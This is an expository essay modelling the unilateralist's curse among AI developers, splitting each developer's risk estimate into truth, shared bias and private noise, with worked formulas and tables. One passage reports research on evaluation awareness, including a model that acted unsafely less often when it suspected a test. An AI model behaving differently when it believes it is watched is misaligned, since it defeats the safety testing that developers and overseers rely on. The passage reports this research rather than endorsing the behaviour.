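# Shared bias and private noise in models of the unilateralist's curse among AI developers

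## What the unilateralist's curse is and how it applies to AI developers

The unilateralist's curse is the tendency of a group to take a harmful step too often when any one member can take it alone. It arises even if every member means well. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the standard account, and one of its examples is geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. Suppose that any of the world's twenty most technologically advanced nations could cool the earth by releasing sulfate aerosols into the air. Each nation weighs the matter separately, and nineteen decide against it. One estimates that the benefits exceed the costs and releases the aerosols, so the average global temperature drops by almost one degree despite the nineteen refusals.

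For the unilateralist's curse to apply, each member of a group must be able to take a step without the others, and the outcome must depend only on whether at least one of them does. The step must have the same value to the world whoever takes it. Each member must want to take it only if it serves the common good, but have to rely on a fallible estimate of whether it does. If the step is in fact harmful, a larger group is more likely to include at least one member who overrates it badly enough to act. The introduction of wild rabbits to Australia is a historical example. Many people could have introduced them in the mid-nineteenth century, and in 1859 the grazier Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two from England, expecting little harm. Their descendants devastated large areas of farmland.

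AI developers can face a choice of this kind when several of them are able to train or release a dangerous system. The number of such developers depends on the system. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) covers the five largest developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models): OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies. The number also grows with time. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, in October 2026 the best open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) matched the cyber capabilities that the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. A step that only a handful of companies can take today may therefore be open to many more within a year. Five is a reasonable starting figure for the number of developers,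 but it will sometimes be too low.

Publishing a model's weights fits the conditions for the curse well. Nobody can recall the weights afterwards, and users can remove the safeguards, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes in its review of open-weight policy in the European Union, the United States, China and the United Kingdom. The same review found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to release. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* says the decision rests solely on each developer's judgment. OpenAI delayed its open-weight model gpt-oss in July 2025 for further safety testing and later released it, and hundreds of versions without the safeguards have since appeared. One cautious company can also do little by holding back. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, points out that withholding a model delays only those actors who have no other route to a comparable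 capability.

Training a dangerous system fits the model less well, because the outcome may depend on which developer does it. A developer with better safeguards might get a better outcome from the same step, in which case the developers are not all estimating the same value. The model is still useful as long as the differences between developers are small compared with the danger they share.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) explicitly apply the curse to AI in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They argue that even developers who try to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe, and that the least cautious of them may then determine the outcome. They also say that a separate pressure, fear of a rival gaining a decisive lead, could drive otherwise responsible actors to cut corners. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026)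 reported that AI executives and researchers increasingly see a race they cannot safely slow on their own. A developer under the curse takes a step because it believes the step is good, whereas a developer in a race may take a step it believes is bad for the world because it expects a rival to take it anyway. Both can contribute to the same release, and an outsider who sees only the release will have trouble telling which did. The original model leaves out competition, so it measures the damage that honest error can do by itself.

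### The original model

Bostrom and colleagues consider N agents, here N developers. The step has a true net value V to everyone, with the risks counted. If V is below zero, nobody should take the step. No developer knows V, but each has an estimate equal to V plus an error. A positive error means that the developer overrates the value of proceeding and so underrates the risk. The errors are independent, so you can't learn anything about one developer's error from another's. Each developer acts if and only if its own estimate is above zero, which may be called the naive rule.

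The chance that somebody acts follows in a few lines. Write F(x) for the probability that an error is no larger than x. A developer's estimate is above zero exactly when its error is larger than −V, so

chance that one given developer holds back = F(−V)

chance that one given developer acts = 1 − F(−V)

Nothing happens only if all N developers hold back. Because the errors are independent, the probability of that is the product of N equal terms, F(−V)^N. A go-ahead, the event that at least one developer takes the step, is everything else:

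chance of a go-ahead = 1 − F(−V)^N

Suppose the errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1, and let V = −1. The unit is arbitrary because only the size of the harm relative to the typical error in judging it matters, and here the two are equal. F(1) is 0.841, so a single developer wrongly acts 15.9% of the time. With four developers, the chance that none acts is 0.841 to the fourth power, or 0.501, so the chance that at least one wrongly acts is 49.9%. With five it is 57.8%. The 2016 paper describes the probability as "passing 50% for just four agents", which is slightly too high because it passes 50% only with the fifth, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.

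| Developers able to act | Chance of a wrongful go-ahead (V = −1) | Average error of the highest estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 15.9% | 0 |
| 2 | 29.2% | 0.56 |
| 3 | 40.4% | 0.85 |
| 4 | 49.9% | 1.03 |
| 5 | 57.8% | 1.16 |
| 9 | 78.9% | 1.49 |
| 20 | 96.8% | 1.87 |

The chance that someone acts rises towards certainty as N grows, unless errors have an upper limit and the step's harm exceeds it. In that case, no one could misjudge the step badly enough to act.

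The chance that a harmful step goes ahead also depends on how harmful it is. With five developers, a mildly harmful step (V = −0.5) goes ahead 84% of the time and a very harmful one (V = −2) about 11% of the time. The chance is 50% at V = −1.13. The expected loss, which is the harm multiplied by its probability, is greatest at a V of about −1 for five developers, because milder steps do less harm and worse ones are harder to mistake for good ones. The low probability for very harmful steps relies on the thin tails of the normal distribution. If large errors are more common than that distribution implies, very harmful steps go ahead more often too.

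The naive rule does almost no damage when a step is good. If V is +1, the group misses out only when all five developers underrate the step badly enough to hold back, which happens about once in 10,000 times. A bad step, however, goes ahead if just one developer overrates it enough to act, so symmetric errors in the individuals produce a lopsided result in the group.

### Why the highest estimate decides

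The unilateralist's curse is closely related to the "winner's curse", which economists know from auctions. Each bidder estimates what an item is worth, the one with the highest estimate wins, and that estimate is probably too high. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, uses this example to introduce the problem: the winner may have paid too much, given that every other participant valued the item at less. Even if the bidders are right on average, the winner tends to overpay, and more so when there are more bidders. *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*, an essay on the same effect in choosing between options, quantifies it for unbiased estimates with normal errors. The highest of three estimates is too high by about 0.85 standard deviations on average, and the highest of thirty by about two. For five the figure is 1.16. In the base case, where the true value is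 −1, the highest of the five estimates therefore averages +0.16, which has the wrong sign.

A bidder in an auction wants a bargain for itself and bears the loss if it wins and overpays. The developer in the model, by contrast, is trying to do what is best for everyone, and everyone bears the loss if it is wrong. Losing money therefore forces bidders to learn from their mistakes, while a mistaken developer may not get that lesson, or may get it only once.

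Bostrom and colleagues also call the curse the obverse of Condorcet's jury theorem, a 1785 result often cited in favor of group decisions. They state the theorem in terms of a group's average estimate, but Condorcet's own version concerns a majority vote between two options, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains. If each voter is more likely than not to pick the right option, all are equally reliable, and their votes are independent, then the majority's chance of being right rises with the size of the group (comparing groups of odd size) and approaches certainty. The five developers of the base case meet these premises, since each judges the step correctly 84.1% of the time. A majority of them would judge it correctly 96.9% of the time. Yet when any one of them can act, the same five developers, with the same errors, wrongly go ahead in 57.8% of cases. Adding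 members improves the average estimate and the majority verdict, but it worsens the highest estimate, which determines the outcome under the naive rule.

Bostrom and colleagues derive their "principle of conformity" from this. Under the principle, people acting for the common good in such a situation should make themselves less likely to take the step alone, or to block alone a step that needs everyone's consent. They can do so by sharing information, deferring to the group or setting a stricter threshold for acting on their own estimates. This adjustment should be large enough that the group as a whole no longer acts, or fails to act, too often.

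### Bias, and the assumption of independence

The curse can affect developers even if they are unbiased. The 2016 paper states that the curse does not come from bias in the individual estimates, and its model assumes that errors are equally likely to fall on either side of the truth. In a note to the working-paper version, *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) grant that optimism bias would raise the risk of a wrongful step, to the point where even a single agent might be likely to take a strongly harmful one. "But this is unrelated to the curse", they add. If estimates lean towards pessimism, they think the curse may sometimes do good by offsetting the excess caution, though they suspect that such cases are rare.

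By definition, shared bias is not part of the unilateralist's curse. The curse is the extra risk that comes from having many agents who can each act, whereas a bias can cause harm with only one. If every estimate in the base case is raised by 1, a lone developer wrongly acts half the time. But a dangerous AI system does the same harm whether the developer that released it was an unlucky outlier or shared the whole industry's overoptimism. The remedy differs, because a developer can discover that it is an outlier by asking the others, but asking them will not reveal a mistake that they all make.

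The model depends more on independence than on the absence of bias. Independence permits multiplying F(−V) by itself N times, and without that step the figure of 57.8% has no basis. In another note in the working paper, attached to their calculation of how cautious each agent should be, Bostrom and colleagues concede that real agents are likely to have "non-independent information" and different starting beliefs. They say that one could allow for this with a far more complex model, but they did not build one. The jury theorem, which uses independence to show that larger groups decide better, has the same problem. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) describe voter independence as "notoriously violated" and replace the classical theorem with one in which large crowds are fallible but still do better than small groups.

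AI developers' errors seem unlikely to be independent. The developers plausibly rely on much of the same published research and many of the same tests, and they hire from one another. If all five made exactly the same error, they would in effect produce one estimate, and the chance of a wrongful go-ahead in the base case would fall back to 15.9%. But in that 15.9% of cases all five would favor the step, so no vote among them would stop it. The truth presumably lies between this extreme and the original model, in which errors are independent. How, then, do shared errors affect the curse and the case for conformity?

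## Splitting a developer's estimate into truth, shared bias and private noise

To allow for errors that developers share, the original model needs one more term. Write X_i for developer i's estimate of the net value of proceeding. Then

X_i = V + B + e_i

V is the true net value. B, the shared bias, is the part of the error common to all developers, and it is positive when the field overrates the value of proceeding. The private noise e_i is developer i's own error. It averages zero, has standard deviation σ (sigma), and is independent of B and of the other developers' noise. If B is zero, this is the original model.

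This structure is familiar in economics. Hellwig, Kohls and Veldkamp (2012), in *Information Choice Technologies*, write each observer's signal about an unknown state as the sum of the state, a noise common to all observers and a noise private to that observer. Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, use a common factor and a private shock to describe the errors of professional forecasters of the US economy.

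If every developer's tests missed the same danger, all their estimates would share the same positive B. One possible source is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) had twelve models classify transcripts as tests or real use. All twelve did well above chance, and the newest model did best within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) points out that safety benchmarks assume behavior under test predicts behavior in deployment. In *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark that runs from chat to robot control, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes where its reasoning showed suspicion of a test, and in 39% of the other hazardous episodes. Developers with similar tests would all underestimate the risk if they took 24% as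 the rate in deployment. Suspicion may not have caused the gap, since *SayDo* found no systematic influence of suspicion on outcomes. B could also be negative, since Li and colleagues note that a model may behave worse in a simulation because it can tell that nothing is at stake.

One team's misreading of its own results is an example of e_i. In spring 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users excessively. According to its post-mortem, offline evaluations generally looked good and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the behavior felt slightly off, but the company released the update anyway. OpenAI also had no deployment evaluation that tracked this kind of flattery. If no other developer had one either, that part of the mistake belongs in B.

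Here is an invented case with V = −1 and B = 0.6:

| Developer | Private noise e_i | Estimate without the shared bias | Actual estimate X_i |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | +0.7 | −0.3 | +0.3 |
| 2 | −0.4 | −1.4 | −0.8 |
| 3 | +0.1 | −0.9 | −0.3 |
| 4 | −1.2 | −2.2 | −1.6 |
| 5 | +0.3 | −0.7 | −0.1 |

Developer 1 wrongly acts, and only because both errors are present. Without the shared bias, its estimate would have been −0.3 and it would have held back. Without private noise, all five developers would have estimated −0.4 and held back.

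An outsider who sees only the last column can measure how far the estimates spread but can't determine the shared bias, B, because a true value of −0.4 with no shared bias would produce the same five numbers. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, call it "difficult, arguably impossible" to separate noise from bias in forecasts of a single event. Separating them takes many past estimates with known outcomes.

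### What the developers estimate, and on what scale

So far the developers have estimated net value. In practice people more often argue about the probability of a catastrophe, and a modeler may prefer to work with that. The two are easy to connect. Suppose that a step brings a gain G if it goes well and a loss L if it ends in catastrophe, and let p be the probability of catastrophe on all the evidence that exists at the time. Proceeding is worthwhile if (1 − p)G is greater than pL, which is the same as

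p/(1 − p) < G/L

The left side is the odds of catastrophe. Taking logarithms of both sides gives a quantity that is above zero exactly when the step is worth taking:

V = log(G/L) − log-odds of p

Log-odds here means the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). A developer that underestimates p overestimates V, so the sign convention still holds. If the catastrophe is 50 times as bad as the gain is good, the break-even probability is just under 2%. With a true probability of 5%, V is −0.97, close to the base-case value. A developer with an error of +1 divides the true odds by about 2.7, so it estimates the risk at 1.9% and goes ahead.

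Estimates of small risks are easier to compare as log-odds than as probabilities. Suppose three developers put the risk at 0.1%, 1% and 10%. Each estimate is ten times the one before, but the gaps between them are 0.9 and 9 percentage points, and the plain average, 3.7%, mostly reflects the highest figure. The log-odds are −6.9, −4.6 and −2.2, which are nearly evenly spaced, and their average corresponds to a probability of about 1%.

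Probabilities also can't go below zero. If the true risk is 1%, an estimate can be at most one percentage point too low but up to 99 points too high, so errors can't be both symmetric and wide, as they are in the base case. Satopää and colleagues make a related objection that between zero and one, a larger bias forces the noise to be smaller, so the two can't vary independently. They work on the probit scale, which converts probabilities into positions on a bell curve and, like log-odds, has no upper or lower limit.

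The best argument for log-odds may be that independent pieces of evidence add up on that scale. *From Agreement to Asymptotic Learning* (Mossel, Sly and Tamuz, 2013) uses this property to combine the private signals of many agents. Each signal contributes the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the signal is if the claim is true than if it is false. If every developer overlooks a finding that should triple the odds of catastrophe, every developer's log-odds are too low by 1.1, whatever else it knows. A developer that should have said 3% says 1%, and one that should have said 50% says 25%. Their errors are 2 and 25 percentage points, but in log-odds both have the same bias of 1.1.

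Log-odds have drawbacks too. An estimate of exactly zero becomes minus infinity, so the modeler has to replace it with a small number (Satopää and colleagues, who face the same problem with probits, use 0.0001). The gap between one in a million and one in a thousand is as wide as the gap between one in a thousand and one in two, though the first gap may not affect any decision. Errors that cancel in log-odds also don't cancel in probabilities, and vice versa. Estimates of 0.1% and 9.2% lie equally far from 1% in log-odds, but their plain average is 4.65%. Whether a group counts as biased can therefore depend on the scale, so a modeler should choose the scale before looking for bias.

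### A fixed bias or a random one

For a single decision, B is a fixed but unknown number. The developers behave as if the true value were V + B, and their remaining errors are independent. Treating B as fixed is the natural way to study the effect of a given blind spot.

Someone who wants to describe many decisions, or one decision before knowing how wrong the field is, can treat B as a random draw instead. The draw happens once per decision and hits every developer alike. Errors are then correlated, and the correlation follows from the equation. Developer i's error is B + e_i and developer j's is B + e_j. Because the private terms are independent of B and of each other, the variance of each error is

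var(B) + σ²

and the only thing the two errors have in common is B, so their covariance is var(B). Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the error correlation:

ρ = var(B) / (var(B) + σ²)

ρ (rho) is the share of total error variance that is common to all developers. At zero every error is private, and at one the developers all make the same error. For a sense of what people who study the same published data can reach, Diebold and colleagues estimate ρ at 0.80 to 0.84 for forecasts of US growth and 0.58 to 0.65 for inflation, depending on how far ahead the forecasters look.

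ρ leaves some things out. It ignores the average level of B. If the field overrated every step by exactly 2, var(B) would be zero and so would ρ, though the bias would be large and entirely shared. A modeler who suspects a standing tilt should give B an average above zero and report it alongside ρ.

The shape of B's distribution matters as well. A hidden danger is often either present or absent. If B is 3 in one decision out of ten and zero in the rest, its variance is 0.81, and with σ = 1, ρ is about 0.45. A bell-shaped distribution with standard deviation 0.9 gives the same ρ, but B would hardly ever reach 3.

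Two calculations with the same ρ can give different risks just because one holds the total error constant and the other holds the private noise constant. The base case has errors with a standard deviation of 1. If that is the total, ρ = 0.5 means that var(B) and σ² are 0.5 each, so σ is about 0.71. If a modeller instead keeps σ at 1 and adds a shared error of the same size, ρ is still 0.5, but the total standard deviation rises to 1.41.

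### Developers and clusters with leanings of their own

A company may be consistently more optimistic than its rivals. To allow for that, add a constant a_i for each developer:

X_i = V + B + a_i + e_i

In a single decision, nobody can tell a developer's constant leaning, a_i, from its noise, e_i, and leaving a_i out of the model makes little difference. Over a series of decisions it makes a large difference, because noise makes a different developer the most optimistic each time, whereas a constant leaning keeps making it the same one.

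Errors may also be clustered, for example among developers that use the same outside evaluator or build on the same open-weight model. We can model this by adding a term C for each cluster. With var(B) = 0.3, var(C) = 0.3 and σ² = 0.4, the errors of two developers have a correlation of 0.6 if they are in the same cluster and 0.3 if they are in different clusters. When errors within each cluster are highly correlated, five developers in two clusters may behave more like two developers than five.

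The shared error may also affect some developers more than others. Diebold and colleagues describe a model in which each forecaster's error includes the common factor multiplied by a number specific to that forecaster. Suppose that var(B) and σ² are both 1. Two developers fully exposed to B have a correlation of 0.5. A developer whose own independent tests halve its exposure to B has a correlation of only 0.32 with either of them. Formal tests on the economists' data rejected equal correlation for both growth and inflation. In a panel of ten forecasters, though, equal correlation was still a decent approximation for growth, since every covariance lay within 10% of the median. Some covariances for inflation differed from the median by more than 30%, which made the approximation poor.

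Each refinement needs data, and there is little of it with about five developers and few past decisions. The three-term equation is therefore the sensible starting point, and a cluster term should have a reason other than a better fit. Satopää and colleagues considered giving every forecaster separate parameters but decided against it, partly because the results have to be logically possible. For example, two forecasters can't each know more than half of everything there is to know and share none of it.

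### Agreement that comes from shared information

It is tempting to read B off the agreement between developers: if they all say much the same, they must share a bias. But they may agree because they are all looking at the truth. V differs from one step to the next, and every competent estimate follows it. If V varies independently of the errors, the correlation between two developers' estimates across many decisions is

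(var(V) + var(B)) / (var(V) + var(B) + σ²)

If var(V) = 4, σ = 1 and var(B) = 0, the developers' estimates have a correlation of 0.8, but their errors are uncorrelated. Calculating the correlation of errors requires knowing the truth, because it must be subtracted from each estimate.

Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, derive the correlation between two judges from five quantities, including how many cues (pieces of evidence) there are, how the judges weight them and how reliable the judges are. The correlation between the cues is central. Judges can therefore agree closely simply because the cues all point to the same answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

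Shared information can also cause shared error, which makes the components harder to separate. *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared* identifies shared information as a frequent source of correlated errors. If all five developers rely on the same accurate but incomplete set of tests, the results move their estimates toward V, but any error caused by the tests' omissions is common to all five and so is part of B.

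### Disagreement that comes from different information

Developers can also differ without any of them making a mistake. Satopää and colleagues built their model, for geopolitical forecasting, around this possibility. They imagine a hidden score that adds up every signal relevant to an event, which happens if the score is above zero. Each forecaster has an interpretation of that score. They define

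bias = average interpretation − average true score

information = covariance of interpretation and true score

noise = variance of interpretation − that covariance

Bias is a systematic tendency to over- or underestimate, information is the variation in estimates that correlates with the outcome, and noise is the variation that doesn't.

In their example, someone tosses a fair coin twice and forecasters give the probability of two heads. A forecaster who knows nothing more says 25%. One who learns the result of the first toss says 0% after tails and 50% after heads. These predictions vary from round to round with a variance of 0.0625. Their covariance with the outcome is also 0.0625, so all the variation comes from information.

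A biased forecaster believes that a fair coin comes up heads 60% of the time. Before seeing any toss, this forecaster puts the chance of two heads at 36%. After seeing the first toss, the forecast is either 0% or 60%, which averages 30% instead of 25%. A noisy forecaster hears about two tosses, only one of which counts, and puts the chance of two heads at 100% if both are heads and 0% otherwise. These forecasts average 25%, which is correct, but their variance is 0.1875. Their covariance with the outcome is still 0.0625, and the remaining 0.125 of the variance is noise.

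Suppose now that one forecaster sees only the first toss and another sees only the second. If the coin lands heads and then tails, the first forecaster says 50% and the second says 0%. Neither is biased or noisy, and both have reasoned perfectly from what they know. Two AI developers' estimates can differ in the same way if each has run a sound test that the other hasn't.

The three-term equation has no separate term for missing information, and Satopää and colleagues use "noise" for errors that forecasters may share. The two sets of terms correspond roughly as follows.

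| What goes wrong | In X_i = V + B + e_i | In the 2021 model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All developers lean the same way in every decision | Average of B | Bias |
| All developers misjudge a particular decision together | Variation in B | Noise, correlated between forecasters |
| One developer misreads its own results | e_i | Noise, uncorrelated |
| One developer lacks facts that another has | Mostly e_i | Less information |

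The sign of the bias can also differ from that in the 2021 model. If the event is a catastrophe, a positive bias there means overestimating the risk, which corresponds to a negative B here.

The last row includes the word "mostly" because ignorance doesn't behave quite like noise. When two heads come up, the forecaster who saw the first toss has predicted 50%, which is too low. In the other cases, this forecaster's predictions are too high on average. These errors are negatively correlated with the truth, whereas e_i is independent of V. The equation therefore fits best if X_i is a developer's raw reading, before it allows for its own fallibility. A developer that thinks steps of this kind are worth zero on average, with a variance of 1, and knows that its errors also have a variance of 1, should halve its reading, for instance from 0.3 to 0.15. This doesn't change the sign, so the decision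 under the naive rule stays the same. A developer that starts out thinking such steps are usually bad would lower its estimate further and might hold back.

### Matching estimates and different thresholds

Actions are easier to observe than estimates, so it is natural to infer the second from the first. Suppose, though, that developer i acts when its estimate exceeds a threshold T_i, which need not be zero. It then acts if

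V + B + e_i − T_i > 0

Only the difference between e_i and T_i matters, so a company with a low threshold looks exactly like one with an optimistic error. If fear of rivals lowers every threshold by 0.5, the result looks exactly like a shared bias of 0.5.

Suppose two developers both put the risk of catastrophe at 2%. One thinks the catastrophe would be 100 times as bad as the gain is good, so its break-even probability is about 1% and it holds back. The other thinks it would be 20 times as bad, so its break-even probability is near 5% and it proceeds. Sharing test results would not change either decision, because the developers disagree only about what is at stake.

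Whether that disagreement counts as noise depends on what the modeler uses X_i to estimate. If X_i is an estimate of net value to everyone, a developer's misjudgment of the stakes is an error that belongs in e_i. If X_i is an estimate of the probability of catastrophe, the same misjudgment belongs in the threshold.

### How a private mistake becomes a shared one

An error doesn't have to stay in the term where it began. Suppose that B is zero and that all five developers have private noise with σ = 1. Developer 1 publishes its estimate, and each of the other four averages the published figure with its own. Developer 2's error is now

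½e_1 + ½e_2

and the other three have the same first half. If developer 1 was too optimistic by 2, it has just made each of the others more optimistic by 1.

Each of the four had good reason to do this, since averaging halved the variance of its error, from 1 to 0.5. But the errors of any two of them now have a correlation of 0.5, up from 0. The variance of the five developers' average error has doubled, from 0.2 to 0.4, because developer 1's error now has a weight of 60% in that average instead of 20%.

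In an extreme version from Mossel and colleagues, a "Senate" of 100 agents, each with a private signal that is right two-thirds of the time, pools its signals and announces a decision. Everyone else then does best to ignore their own signal and follow the Senate, so the chance of a mistake depends only on the Senate, however many people follow. With 100 senators a mistake is very unlikely, but a Senate of five with equally accurate signals would be wrong 21% of the time, and so would everyone who followed it. Something similar happens when developers buy the same outside evaluation. Hellwig and colleagues observe that in information markets, a seller who discovers a signal once and sells exact copies gives every buyer the same noise.

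Methods, like estimates, spread in this way. In an early benchmark of evaluation awareness, Needham and colleagues asked every model the same five questions, which they had picked because they worked well on GPT-4.1. Li and colleagues found that a fixed set can understate other models' ability to spot a test by up to 0.08, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Every developer that borrowed the questions would have risked erring in the same direction. Li and colleagues published a remedy, which is to choose the questions separately for each model, so any developer can now remove that error from its own tests.

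## Calculating the chance that someone wrongly goes ahead

Under the naive rule, developer i acts when V + B + e_i is above zero, which means when its private noise e_i is larger than −V − B. Suppose that the noise follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Write Φ(x) for the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1) is no larger than x. Dividing by σ puts the noise on that standard scale, so

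chance that one given developer holds back = Φ((−V − B)/σ)

For a given B, the developers' remaining errors are independent, so the rest follows as in the original model:

chance of a go-ahead = 1 − Φ((−V − B)/σ)^N

The typical developer, whose private noise is zero, estimates V + B. The fraction in the formula is a safety margin that measures how many standard deviations of noise that estimate lies below zero. In the base case (V = −1, B = 0, σ = 1, N = 5), the margin is 1 and the chance that someone wrongly goes ahead is 57.8%.

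The table shows what happens to five developers facing a step with V = −1 when the noise and the shared bias change.

| Private noise (σ) | B = 0 | B = 0.5 | B = 1 | B = 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 10.9% | 57.8% | 96.9% | 99.99% |
| 1 | 57.8% | 84.2% | 96.9% | 99.7% |
| 2 | 84.2% | 92.3% | 96.9% | 99.0% |

Some figures appear twice because noise and shared bias affect the chance only through the margin. Doubling the noise or adding a shared bias of 0.5 cuts the base-case margin from 1 to 0.5 and raises the chance to 84.2%. Someone who knew only how often harmful steps went ahead could not tell whether noise or shared bias was the cause.

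### More developers, more noise

Adding a developer always raises the chance of a go-ahead. Write q for the chance that one developer holds back. When the group grows from N to N + 1, the chance rises by

q^N − q^(N+1) = q^N(1 − q)

which is positive as long as q is between zero and one, as it always is with normal noise. The extra developer changes the outcome only if everyone else holds back and it acts. In the base case the first five all hold back 42.2% of the time and a sixth would act 15.9% of the time, so it adds 6.7 percentage points. With a shared bias of 1.5, the first five almost never all hold back and the sixth adds only 0.2 points.

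As N grows, q^N shrinks towards zero, so the chance that someone wrongly goes ahead approaches certainty. A shared bias towards caution slows this but doesn't prevent it, as Bostrom and colleagues point out in a note on pessimism bias. If B is −1, the chance that at least one of five developers wrongly goes ahead is 10.9%, compared with 57.8% if they are unbiased. But with 38 developers who share the same cautious bias, the chance is slightly higher than with five unbiased ones.

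The effect of noise is less simple. Differentiating the go-ahead formula with respect to σ gives

N × Φ(m)^(N−1) × φ(m) × (−V − B)/σ²

where m is the margin and φ is the height of the bell curve. Every factor is positive except possibly −V − B, so that factor alone determines the sign. While V + B is below zero, the typical developer correctly opposes the step. Noise then produces the occasional enthusiast, and more noise means more wrongful go-ahead decisions. When V + B is exactly zero, each developer is as likely to act as not, whatever the noise, and five of them go ahead 96.9% of the time. Above zero, the typical developer already favors proceeding, so noise produces dissenters. The chance falls as σ rises, as in the last column of the table, but only slightly, because all five have to dissent to prevent the step.

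Shared bias limits how much developers can gain from reducing the noise in their private judgments. To lower the chance of a wrongful go-ahead to 5% in the base case, they would have to cut their noise from 1 to 0.43. With a shared bias of 0.5, they would have to cut it to 0.22. With a shared bias of 1 or more, no reduction would be enough, and above 1, reducing the noise makes a wrongful go-ahead more likely.

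### How optimistic is the most optimistic developer?

The outcome under the naive rule depends on the highest estimate, so it helps to know how wrong that estimate is on average. Let m_N be the expected value of the highest of N independent standard normal draws. All N draws are below x with probability Φ(x)^N. Differentiating this gives the density of the highest draw, and averaging x over that density gives

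m_N = ∫ x N Φ(x)^(N−1) φ(x) dx

The integral m_N is 1/√π (0.56) for two draws, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten. These values agree with the exact expected ranges (highest minus lowest) in *Mean Width of a Regular Simplex* (2011). The normal distribution is symmetric, so the lowest draw averages −m_N and the range averages twice m_N. For five draws the expected range is about 2.33, half of which is 1.16.

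The developers' errors are not standard normal draws, but B shifts them all equally and σ stretches the noise. Shifting and stretching a set of numbers doesn't change their order. The expected highest value therefore shifts and stretches in the same way, a rule that Wu and Tong (2026), in *orderStatMoments*, build into their software for calculating such averages. Hence

expected error of the most optimistic developer = B + σ × m_N

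The first term is shared bias, which is present even with a single developer. The second is the curse's contribution, which is zero for one developer and grows with the number of developers. The two terms are equal when B = σ × m_N, so with five developers, shared bias contributes more than the curse once B exceeds 1.16σ.

The break-even point moves slowly as the number of developers grows. According to *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018), a paper on random networks that uses the same quantity, m_N grows roughly like √(2 log N) when N is large. Going from five developers to ten raises m_N by 0.38, and even with a thousand developers it is only 3.24. If the shared bias B is 1 and σ is 0.5, the curse contributes 0.58 with five developers, and it would take 28 developers for the curse to contribute more than the bias.

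Break-even on average optimism isn't quite the same as break-even on risk. Another way to compare the two is to take a single developer and ask how much bias would make it as likely to act wrongly as five unbiased developers are as a group. With σ = 1, the answer depends on the harm:

| True value of the step (V) | Chance with one unbiased developer | Chance with five unbiased developers | Bias that gives one developer the same chance as the five |
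| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.5 | 30.9% | 84.2% | 1.50 |
| −1 | 15.9% | 57.8% | 1.20 |
| −2 | 2.3% | 10.9% | 0.77 |

At V = −1 the result is close to 1.16. For a very harmful step, a smaller bias raises the chance of error as much as the curse does. Having five developers multiplies a lone developer's chance of error by at most five, whereas a shift in the estimate has no such limit and multiplies small chances most. The rule of 1.16σ is therefore a fair guide for steps whose harm is about the size of the typical error in judging them, but it understates the importance of shared bias for catastrophic steps.

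### Moving error from private to shared

So far B has been a fixed number. To see what correlation does, treat B as random with an average of zero and hold the total variance of each developer's error at 1. With a share ρ of that variance common to all, each developer's error is

√ρ × Z + √(1 − ρ) × u_i

where Z is a single standard normal draw that all developers share and u_i is developer i's own. Nobel (2023), in *Gaussian Comparison*, uses the same construction, with Z as the "common signal". It keeps each developer exactly as reliable as before. Whatever ρ is, a given developer wrongly favors the base-case step 15.9% of the time.

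The chance of a go-ahead now takes two steps. First suppose that Z has a particular value z. The shared bias is then √ρ × z, the private noise has standard deviation √(1 − ρ), and the earlier formula applies. Then average the result over all the values that Z could have taken, giving each the weight φ(z) that the bell curve assigns to it:

chance of a go-ahead = 1 − ∫ Φ((−V − √ρ × z)/√(1 − ρ))^N φ(z) dz

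For ρ = 0.5 and V = −1, the expression inside Φ simplifies to 1.41 − z. If z is −1, the field is too pessimistic by 0.71, and the chance that at least one of five developers goes ahead is 3.9%. If z is 0, there is no shared bias and the chance is 33.6%. If z is +1, the field is too optimistic by 0.71 and the chance is 87.4%. Averaging over the bell curve for z gives an overall chance of 41.4%.

A correlation of 0.5 can arise naturally. In medical trials that compare several treatments with one control group, a fluke in the control group distorts every comparison. *Dunnett's and Tukey's procedures under mixed model covariance structures* (2026) identifies the shared term at ρ = 0.5 with the control group's average. Developers would be in the same position if they all measured their new models against one baseline that was as uncertain as each developer's own measurement.

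The next table adds ρ = 0.8, the low end of what Diebold and colleagues estimated for forecasts of US growth.

| Error correlation (ρ) | Chance of a wrongful go-ahead | Chance that all five favor the step | Average number in favor when at least one is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 57.8% | 0.01% | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 41.4% | 1.5% | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 30.5% | 5.3% | 2.6 |
| 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 5 |

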